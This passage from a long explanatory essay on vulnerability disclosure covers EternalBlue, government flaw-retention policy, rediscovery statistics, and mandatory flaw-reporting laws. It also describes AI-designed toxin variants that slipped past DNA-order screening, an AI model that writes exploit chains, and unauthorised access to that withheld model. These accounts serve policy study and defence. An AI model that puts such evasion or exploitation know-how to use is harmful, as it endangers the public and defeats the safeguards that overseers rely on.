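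Several governments have offered researchers some safe harbour, meaning protection if they follow certain rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A US copyright exemption, which the Library of Congress renewed for three years in 2024, lets researchers get past digital locks on software to test it. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect finders who report promptly, do no damage and seek no improper profit. The same month a British minister said the government wanted to create a legal defence for researchers. Many companies also promise not to sue people who follow their reporting rules.

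These protections have large gaps. The Justice Department's policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting, and a later administration can withdraw it. A company's promise covers only its own products, so it helps little when a flaw involves products from several makers.

Even a generous anti-hacking law would not have decided the Megamos case, because Volkswagen sued over confidential information and did not need to show that anyone had hacked anything. A 2016 European directive now expressly allows people to learn a trade secret by taking apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. A contract can create such a duty, as some AI companies' agreements with outside testers do. The directive also forbids using a secret if the user ought to have known that it came from someone who was using it unlawfully. That is close to what the judge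 held against the three researchers in 2013, so a finder who learns a cipher cheaply from a product on sale still has to ask where the seller got it.

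## EternalBlue and the flaws that governments keep

Volkswagen wanted to keep a flaw secret because it could not easily repair it. An intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret so that it can go on using it to read other people's files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and also helps protect American government networks, so a flaw in a popular program helps it spy but also endangers the networks it protects. The NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years. Then it lost control of its exploit for that flaw, and other people used the exploit in two of the most damaging computer attacks on record.

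### Five years of use

EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, attacked the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. It worked without anyone opening a document or clicking on a link. This made it useful for spying, and also for building a worm, which spreads by using each infected computer to attack others.

The people who used EternalBlue knew how dangerous it was. A Washington Post story, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, describes former employees marvelling at its power and the havoc it could cause if it got loose. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft, but the NSA kept using it. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes a former official who called the haul of intelligence "unreal". It also quotes a former employee who feared that a target would discover the exploit and turn it on the United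 States, in which case "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

Using the exploit carried a real risk of discovery. In its early years it often crashed the computers it attacked, so staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue error screen Windows shows when it crashes. An administrator who had recorded the network traffic just before such a crash would have had a copy of the attack.

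In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools, starting with ones that attacked network equipment from Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators doubted the tools came from an insider leak like Edward Snowden's or a break-in at NSA headquarters. Their main theory was that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. The agency had reportedly known about the mistake for some time. It watched for signs of anyone else using the tools, saw none, and did not warn the equipment makers.

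That theory concerned the first batch of tools. The public still does not know how the group got EternalBlue. Two people who had worked for the NSA later went to prison for taking classified files home, but prosecutors never publicly accused either of supplying the Shadow Brokers.

### From patch to worm

Once the NSA learned of the theft, it told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, as part of what CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions, described as a bundle of attack tools. The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May. Users had 31 days to install the patch before the exploit became public and 59 days before the worm struck. With the first version of Code Red, they had 24 days between the patch and the worm.

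WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 infected computers, and Fortune (2017) reported victims in at least 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. A British researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it attacked. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

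NotPetya followed on 27 June. Attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the same two governments identified them as Russian military. Inside a company, it spread using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could let it into a network of patched ones. It also demanded payment, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that WannaCry and NotPetya each cost billions.

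Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss of the exploit to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. The comparison is fair about the NSA's carelessness, but an army cannot disable a stolen missile by contacting its manufacturer. The NSA could come close to disabling the exploit by telling Microsoft about the flaw, and it did so, which let Microsoft release a patch a month before the leak.

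The NSA did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, counts this as a failure. Microsoft's bulletin rated the flaw critical but named no finder, so an administrator reviewing that month's patches had no way to know that spies had used this flaw for years and that thieves now had the exploit. A public warning would have led some people to patch sooner. It would also have shown every attacker which patch to examine, though a month later the Shadow Brokers gave attackers the exploit itself, which was more useful.

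The stronger criticism is about the five years before. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) complained that the agency considered disclosure only when it could no longer prevent a leak. According to the security company Kaspersky, nearly all of WannaCry's victims ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. Reporting the flaw in 2012 would probably have prevented most of the damage, because far fewer computers stay unpatched for five years than for two months, and every new machine in the meantime would have come with the repair. Attackers would still have learned from patch diffing how to exploit the flaw then, and some owners would have ignored the patch, as many did in 2017. The agency would also have lost years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

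### A Chinese group with the same tools

In May 2019 the American security company Symantec reported in *Buckeye* that the NSA had lost control of some of its tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. By March 2016, thirteen months before the April 2017 leak, a group called Buckeye was using a version of DoublePulsar, a back door that the NSA installed on computers after breaking in with an exploit. Researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

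Buckeye installed the back door with its own exploit tool and, as far as anyone knows, did not have EternalBlue. The tool used two Windows flaws. Microsoft fixed one, which other NSA exploits had also used, in the March 2017 patch. Symantec reported the other, a zero-day, in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it the following March, three years after Buckeye's first known attacks with the tool.

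Symantec thought Buckeye had probably captured the code during an NSA attack on Buckeye's computers and used it to build its own version. The main evidence for this is that Buckeye's versions differed from the leaked ones and seemed newer, so they probably came from another source. The Hacker News (2019) lists two explanations that Symantec considered less likely, a poorly secured NSA server and a rogue insider. Symantec's announcement, published by Scoop as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, called this the first case the company had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and attacking others with them. CERT-EU was more cautious and wrote that nobody knew how Buckeye got the tool.

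If Symantec is right, this is very close to what the former NSA employee had feared. Each time a spy uses an exploit against a skilled opponent, the opponent receives a copy, and the best targets for intelligence are often the people most able to notice. The case also casts doubt on the NSA's reported habit of watching for misuse and being reassured when it finds none, because Buckeye had used its tools for about three years before Symantec made the connection public.

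### "Nobody but us"

American agencies are supposed to settle such questions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments weigh their competing interests (the "equities") and decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the maker. The process dates from 2010 but was little known until 2014, when the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the web's traffic, led people to ask whether the NSA had known about it. The agency said it had not. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then published the questions he wanted officials to consider. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reprints them.

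Several of his questions concern the harm if the flaw stays open: how widely important systems use the software, what a hostile country or criminal could do with the flaw, how likely someone else is to find it, and whether the government would notice if others were exploiting it. Against that harm, officials should weigh how badly they need the intelligence and whether they can get it another way. He also raised a possible compromise, in which the government uses a flaw briefly and then discloses it.

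In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published the rules for deciding which flaws the government keeps secret. Departments such as Commerce and the Treasury sit on the board alongside the intelligence agencies. Members vote if they cannot agree, and every year they reconsider the flaws they have kept. But agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI reportedly paid around $1 million for a way into a locked iPhone, then said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details.

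The public figures reveal little about the flaws the government keeps. In 2015 the NSA said it had released more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. In that percentage, EternalBlue would count as just one unreleased flaw, however much damage it could do. In a later report, the government counted 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, ten of them after officials reconsidered an earlier decision, but gave no number for the flaws still secret.

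Officials call the flaws that seem safest to keep "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained the term in 2013 with the example of an encryption weakness that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. If no other country has the computers, keeping the weakness secret puts Americans at very little risk.

That reasoning holds when attackers would need a building full of computers to exploit the flaw. With EternalBlue, the only obstacle was not knowing about the flaw, and the exploit was a file that anyone could copy. Once it leaked, criminals could use it without the skill needed to make it. An agency that applies the NOBUS test therefore has to consider who might steal the exploit or catch it in use, as well as who might find the flaw.

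### What a government gains by keeping a flaw

The usual argument for keeping flaws is that rival governments keep theirs. If the United States reports a flaw that only it knows about, it loses a way to spy, while its rivals keep all of theirs. By this reasoning, a flaw is clearly worth reporting only if a rival has it too, because fixing it also takes it away from the rival, but neither side knows which flaws they share.

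Ablon and Bogart add that there is a case for keeping a flaw secret whether flaws are plentiful or rare. If they are plentiful, repairing one achieves little, as Pete Lindstrom had argued in 2003. If they are rare and very hard to find, a rival is unlikely to find the same one. They also point out that attackers often don't need a zero-day, because so many organisations leave known flaws unpatched.

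Opponents reply that even a small chance of disaster can be too great a risk. Suppose a rival has a 5.7 percent chance of finding a flaw in a given year, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of leading to an attack as costly as NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in damage. The expected loss from keeping the flaw is 0.057 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $57 million a year. Whether the intelligence is worth that much depends on the flaw. The hospitals and shipping companies that would bear the loss have no say in the decision.

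An agency can keep some flaws and report others. Ablon and Bogart suggest that it may need only a few flaws in each program as a reserve and could report similar ones to the program's maker. This would reduce the danger to the public without hindering spying much, provided that fixing the reported flaws did not lead the maker to the reserve. Engineers who find one flaw tend to search the code around it, so the reported flaws would have to be far from the reserved ones in the code.

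### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Both sides of this argument need to know how often rediscovery happens. People usually cite two studies from 2017, often as though they contradicted each other.

Ablon and Bogart, of the American research institute RAND, obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group they called BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 to 30 exploits that the group considered too sensitive. By March 2016, other people had found and published the flaws behind 75 of the 207, and BUSBY had published eight itself.

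The researchers estimated how long exploits stay secret from 127 that had known starting dates and were either still secret or had been discovered by someone else. Many were still secret when the study stopped, so the researchers fitted a curve that allowed for exploits whose full lifespans were unknown, as medical researchers do for patients who outlive a trial. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter became known within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

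They also looked at BUSBY's stock one year at a time, removing the flaws that had become public. In the median year, outsiders found and published 5.76 percent of the stock. Supporters of government secrecy often quote this figure as 5.7 percent.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used software makers' records of 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android.

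Many people still cite a higher range from the paper's first version, which Naked Security reported as 15 to 20 percent a year. Herr and colleagues lowered it three months later because some of the duplicates in Chrome's records turned out to be repeated reports from Google's own testing software or from the same person. They also removed an estimate that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use, though it still appears in the first version's abstract.

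If somebody else has a chance *r* of finding a flaw each year, and that chance stays constant, the probability that nobody else has found it after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5.7 percent a year, the flaw has about a 75 percent chance (0.943^5) of staying secret for five years.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Unshared after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
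| 12.7% | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

So even at the lowest rate, there is a one in four chance that somebody else finds a flaw that an agency keeps for as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue. Keeping more flaws raises the risk. If an agency keeps ten flaws and each has a 12.7 percent chance of being found within a year, there is about a 74 percent chance that someone finds at least one of them in that time.

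The lowest rate is also hard to reconcile with RAND's own data. At 5.7 percent a year, a secret would last about 17 years on average, but Ablon and Bogart found an average of 6.9. Half of their 127 exploits were known after 5.07 years, when about three quarters should still have been secret at that rate. An average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of about 13.5 percent, close to the revised figure from the other study. The 5.7 percent is lower partly because it describes the median year. It also covers a larger stock, including flaws that had disappeared when makers rewrote their code and flaws of unknown status, both of which the average life excludes. The average life is the better guide for an official who wants to know how long a useful secret will last.

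The match with the second study is partly luck, because the two samples are so different. BUSBY's people were looking for flaws that would work reliably for a paying customer, mostly in closed software such as Microsoft's. Google and Mozilla receive reports from thousands of people, many of whom use similar automatic tools to compete for the same rewards, so these people would be expected to find the same flaws more often. But software makers have little reason to record duplicates after they release a patch, so the second study could count only those reported before the patch. More than 60 percent of the duplicates for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. It is unclear whether people then stopped finding those flaws or just had no reason to report them.

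Neither study could count anyone who found a flaw and told nobody, so the true rates are probably higher. Buckeye did not report its zero-day to Microsoft, and a criminal with a profitable exploit would not report it either.

The yearly chance that someone else will find a flaw isn't really constant either. Heartbleed went unnoticed in OpenSSL for more than two years, and then Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. A new tool, or a published flaw in the same part of a program, can lead many people to search the same code at once. An agency that has kept a flaw secret for four years should not assume that the risk of discovery will be as low in the fifth.

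The formula also covers only rediscovery, but EternalBlue stopped being secret because it was stolen. If we add a 3 percent chance each year that someone steals or leaks the exploit, the five-year figure in the first row falls from 75 to 64 percent. This calculation still understates the harm from theft, because a thief can take the whole collection at once, while rivals usually rediscover flaws one at a time.

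Both studies predate AI models that can find serious flaws, so their rates are likely to be too low now. More frequent rediscovery was one of Project Zero's reasons for shortening its deadlines in 2026, and that year's simultaneous finds in PHP and other software also suggest that rediscovery is becoming more common. If the yearly chance of rediscovery rose to 50 percent, a flaw would have only a 3 percent chance of going five years without someone else finding it. The rate could rise faster than the number of people searching, because many of them use the same few models and are likely to find the same flaws. AI also makes it easier for a spy agency to replace a flaw it has disclosed, which weakens the argument that the agency loses something valuable by reporting one.

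### Laws that send flaws to the state

A government can also learn of unrepaired flaws by requiring companies to report them. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within two days of learning of it. People may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, except by arrangement with the maker and the ministry. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. If a company takes 90 days to write a patch, the ministry knows about the flaw for at least 88 days before the patch is ready.

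Two months after the rules took effect, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. On 24 November he reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains Log4j, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The flaw, later known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December, and the ministry said it first learned of the flaw that day from someone other than Alibaba. The ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

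Alibaba had not made Log4j, and the rules only encourage people who find flaws in other makers' software to report them to the ministry. Chinese researchers could see from the suspension that the ministry was serious about wanting these reports. The suspension probably made little difference to Log4Shell, since a fix was already under way, but it gives a company in Alibaba's position a strong reason to tell the ministry about the next flaw at the same time as the maker, or before.

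What the ministry does with the reports is only partly known. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares them with bodies that include the Ministry of State Security, which researchers have linked to Buckeye. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rules might explain why Chinese government hackers were using more zero-days. Neither has shown that a particular attack began with a mandatory report. Still, a spy agency with access to such a list would not have to find the flaws itself, and its rivals could not use rediscovery rates to judge how safe their own secrets were.

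The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much narrower. From 11 September 2026, it requires makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The response team may delay sharing them with other countries if spreading the details would be dangerous.

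Because somebody is already exploiting the flaw, the maker gives away less than it would under the Chinese rules. More than 50 security specialists still objected to the draft law in 2023. They feared that governments would use the reports for spying, and that thieves would target a central collection of unpatched flaws, as they had targeted the archive of the Zardoz mailing list around 1990. The risk of theft remains even if every official who sees the reports is honest.

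The United States has chosen a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of essential services. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, check those found, and help decide which to repair first. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Egypt Independent, 2026), a CNN report, describes industries hurrying to catch up with AI models that can find and exploit flaws.

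| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Any that a maker learns of in its product | Those that attackers are already exploiting | Those that participants choose to share |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours | None |
| Recipient | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA | Gold Eagle |

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises were overblown, though the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

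That would be useful, since defenders now receive more reports than they can handle. But companies will share their worst flaws only if they trust the recipients, and the order names the head of the NSA among the officials the Treasury had to consult. The order contains no promise that the agency will not use a flaw reported to the clearinghouse before the maker has patched it.

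## The 2025 flaw in DNA-order screening

Companies that report their flaws to Gold Eagle have to trust whoever receives the reports. A team led by Microsoft faced a similar problem in October 2023, when it found a way past the checks that stop people from buying the DNA of dangerous toxins and viruses. The team kept the finding confidential while others repaired the checks. It published the finding in *Science* two years later, but limited access to part of the evidence to readers who apply to see it.

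### How a company checks a DNA order

A biologist who wants to study a protein can order DNA that contains the instructions for making it. She sends the sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does.

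Suppliers check both the order and the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The supplier also checks whether the customer's institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience, said his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He concluded that hardly anyone tries to misuse the service. The figure is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only orders that somebody noticed.

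The software looks for resemblance because no database could list every harmful protein. A typical protein has about 300 amino acids, so there are 20^300 possible chains of that length, a number with 391 digits. Checking for resemblance was good enough for a long time because anyone who wanted a toxin had to copy a natural one. That is less true now that AI tools can design new proteins.

### Seventy-two proteins

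In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete case to present. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer on his staff, whether freely available design tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening missed it. These tools can propose new sequences that should fold into a given shape, much as a writer can paraphrase a sentence and keep its meaning.

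Wittmann started with ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and generated thousands of versions on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran them through their screening software, which missed virtually all of them. The same method could disguise other proteins and get past other companies' software, so he had found an attack technique. Diggans said on Microsoft Research's podcast that this made the problem unusual, because suppliers had no fixed set of new sequences to add to their databases.

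The full study covered 62 toxins, most of them under export controls, and ten viral proteins. The team generated more than 75,000 variants of these proteins and tested four screening programs on them. Before the repair, some programs flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Afterwards, the programs caught about 97 percent of those variants on average.

The team used software to predict which variants were "most likely to work", based on how closely each should fold like the original. It did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the 75,000 variants would have harmed anyone. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that making and testing them would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out.

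Later experiments used harmless proteins as stand-ins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) take the results as evidence that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and looks different enough to get past the repaired software. The original software was flawed, since it missed sequences it was supposed to catch, but the danger to the public in 2023 may have been small.

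### A fortnight to repair, two years to publish

Wittmann and Horvitz dated their first report 27 October 2023, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's page on Horvitz's website. The Tech (2025) reported that a White House biosecurity official held up the paper at the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. Wittmann and Horvitz showed it to a few trusted people, including some in government, and one official called it the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

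Horvitz then asked Microsoft's security staff how they handled zero-days. On their advice, he set up a repair team modelled on computer emergency response teams such as CERT/CC, with experts from DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and research groups. The team chose coordinated disclosure.

Wittmann recalled that the major screening programs had a patch within a week or two. Those first changes dealt with ricin, and the team still had to find out whether they worked for other proteins. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the whole confidential repair took ten months. Around July 2024, the team described the flaw and the patches to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in ten countries. The first public version of the paper appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the final version on 2 October 2025.

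The first patch took two weeks and publication took 23 months, compared with the 90 days that Project Zero allowed software makers. Wittmann said the team spent most of that time working out what it could responsibly publish. The wait is easier to defend here than it would be for a program like Ana's document reader, because people who might be poisoned can't patch a supplier's screening software or switch it off, as Ana's users can with her program. But a supplier outside the consortium may have had no warning until December 2024, and governments were meanwhile writing rules on screening without a public account of how it could fail.

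### The bird flu papers of 2011

Biologists had already been through a similar dispute, which ended with everything published. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on the bird flu virus H5N1 to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Each group had made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

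In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never made such a request before. The board wanted health officials and flu researchers to have the full papers so that countries monitoring bird flu could watch for dangerous changes in the virus. But nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified, sending them the details and keeping the details from spreading further. The US government promised to set one up.

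It had not done so by February 2012, when the World Health Organization gathered experts in Geneva, most of them flu researchers. They concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and new information suggesting the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than it had feared. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full, and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

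The new information may have been enough to change the board's mind. But the board had no way to share the details selectively, so it could only withhold them from the health officials who needed them or release them to everyone. Secrecy was also a weak option by then, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta before the board saw the paper.

### Who may see the withheld material

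The Microsoft team faced the same problem with its own paper. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full disclosure and others wanted restraint, and the reviewers for *Science* asked for sensitive details that the team had left out. This time, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, agreed to hold the details and run a managed-access scheme for them. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to accept such an arrangement.

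Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the paper's authors, explained that the team assessed how much each item would help an attacker who already had all the publicly available information. The team sorted the items that might help into three tiers.

| Withheld material | What it might save an attacker |
|---|---|
| The rewritten protein sequences | Setting up and running the design tools |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Finding out by trial which ones get caught |
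| The computer code | Assembling the whole process from its parts |

Applicants give IBBIS their name, their institution and how they plan to use the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Alexanian said that most people with a recognised institution and a relevant reason should get access, and that someone without an institution can explain why. IBBIS tells applicants why it refused them and lets them dispute the reasons. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

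Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Material can be declassified once the risk has subsided, though Microsoft's description gives no date for reviewing it.

### What a capable group could work out anyway

Jacob Beal, whose company makes one of the screening programs, had a rule of thumb that the team could tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such people already knew enough to be included. He compared keeping the secret from them to putting up a door behind someone who has already come in, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, an article on Microsoft's research blog.

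By that standard, the scheme keeps little from a capable group. Richard Moulange pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the design tools were off the shelf and open-weight. Anyone can read the team's general approach in the paper and its supplement, and a group that understood it could produce its own variants and code. Alexanian claimed only that the withheld files might make an attacker's work easier.

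The record of which variants the software flagged is harder to recreate, because companies that make or use the screening programs helped to produce it. It would also be useful to an attacker. In Swire's terms, ordering DNA is more like walking up to the covered pit than like testing a program at home. Someone who orders a disguised toxin without knowing whether the software will catch it will probably fail at the first attempt, and the supplier will have a name and a delivery address. A list of the variants that got through would remove much of that risk. Like the Zardoz archive on a smaller scale, the record has to be guarded, and IBBIS must do so until suppliers have closed the remaining gaps.

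The other two tiers mainly hinder people who could do the laboratory work but not the computing. Perhaps very few of those people also want to poison anyone, and the computing gets easier as AI models take over more programming. The tiers therefore provide little protection, though they ask honest researchers only to fill out an application form and promise confidentiality. That promise could become a nuisance if a researcher found a mistake in the results and could not publish the data that proved it.

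The scheme's clearest success was getting more of the study published. Alexanian said the team restored a lot of information between the December 2024 version and the final paper. She had also heard from protein designers that the study's data made it more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity. WBHM describes an earlier case in which researchers had an AI model design 40,000 possible nerve agents in under six hours. They reported the experiment as a warning but withheld the chemical structures.

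Little was published about the scheme in 2026. Wittmann and colleagues used the same application process for the data from their follow-up study, published in July, but they did not report how many people had applied for the first set or how many IBBIS had turned down. The approach has not become routine either. In August, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* was still recommending that the United States develop criteria for removing risky details from papers, and secure platforms for sharing those details with vetted researchers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply tiered access to the design tools themselves. That would do more to stop a capable group than restricting access to one study's files, but only for future tools, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

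The follow-up study was mostly reassuring. The team tested the four patched programs on short pieces of the rewritten sequences, which are harder to recognise than whole ones. Two of the programs did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of software to fail if design tools become able to make functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Suppliers would then need software that predicts what a protein does, as *Beyond sequence similarity* also argues, and none is ready for use. Whoever first shows that a design tool can do this cannot count on a patch within a fortnight, and will be in much the same position as Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2011.

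## Claude Mythos: withholding a model that finds flaws

Microsoft's team could hold back its results but not the protein-design tools, which anyone could already download. A company that builds a powerful new AI model can still keep the model private. If the model can find flaws and write exploits, withholding it delays every attack people would have built with it, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did this in April 2026. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had tried something similar seven years earlier with a much weaker model.

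### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues text by predicting what comes next). The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

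In May, OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions every few months and watch for misuse in between. In August it released a version half the size of the full model. By then, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2, so keeping the full model private had given OpenAI a lead of six months at most. Some of the people who copied it were cautious too. *Addendum* explains that its writer had built a copy but decided not to release it, partly because somebody could have used it as a cheap starting point for a better one.

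OpenAI published the full model in November. Other groups had released larger models since August, so holding it back no longer protected anyone. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In its August review, OpenAI had concluded that staged release, along with sharing models with selected partners, would probably be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI. The evidence for this was thin, because when hardly anyone misuses a model, no one can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. OpenAI did learn how quickly others could copy a model once they knew it was possible.

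### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make it generally available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the model finds flaws. Someone gives it a program and a short instruction. The model reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. Anthropic had not trained it to do this. The ability came from general improvements in reasoning about code and working without help.

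According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Ozment had found that flaws in this carefully maintained system were getting harder to find, but at least part of that trend reflected the limits of the people looking. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which a huge number of programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

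*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find flaws. In Linux, for instance, the model chained several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Project Zero had defended publishing unpatched flaws by arguing that an attacker still had to build the rest of the chain, but that argument is much weaker if a model can build it.

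### Who got access

Anthropic offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

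Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start, as the 2008 embargo on the DNS flaw did, except that the DNS engineers knew which flaw they had to fix before it became public.

A small group got around the restrictions on Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. The group met in a private chat channel about unreleased AI models, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used previously leaked information about Anthropic's practices to guess where the model was. It had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

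This was less serious than the theft of EternalBlue. Whoever stole EternalBlue had a file they could keep, while this group could only send requests to a model on somebody else's servers, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. But the group had shown its access to a reporter, which a spy agency would not have done.

Defenders who rely on managed access can also lose it. In June, the US government issued an order about a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released to the public. The order also forced Anthropic to disable Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for all its customers.

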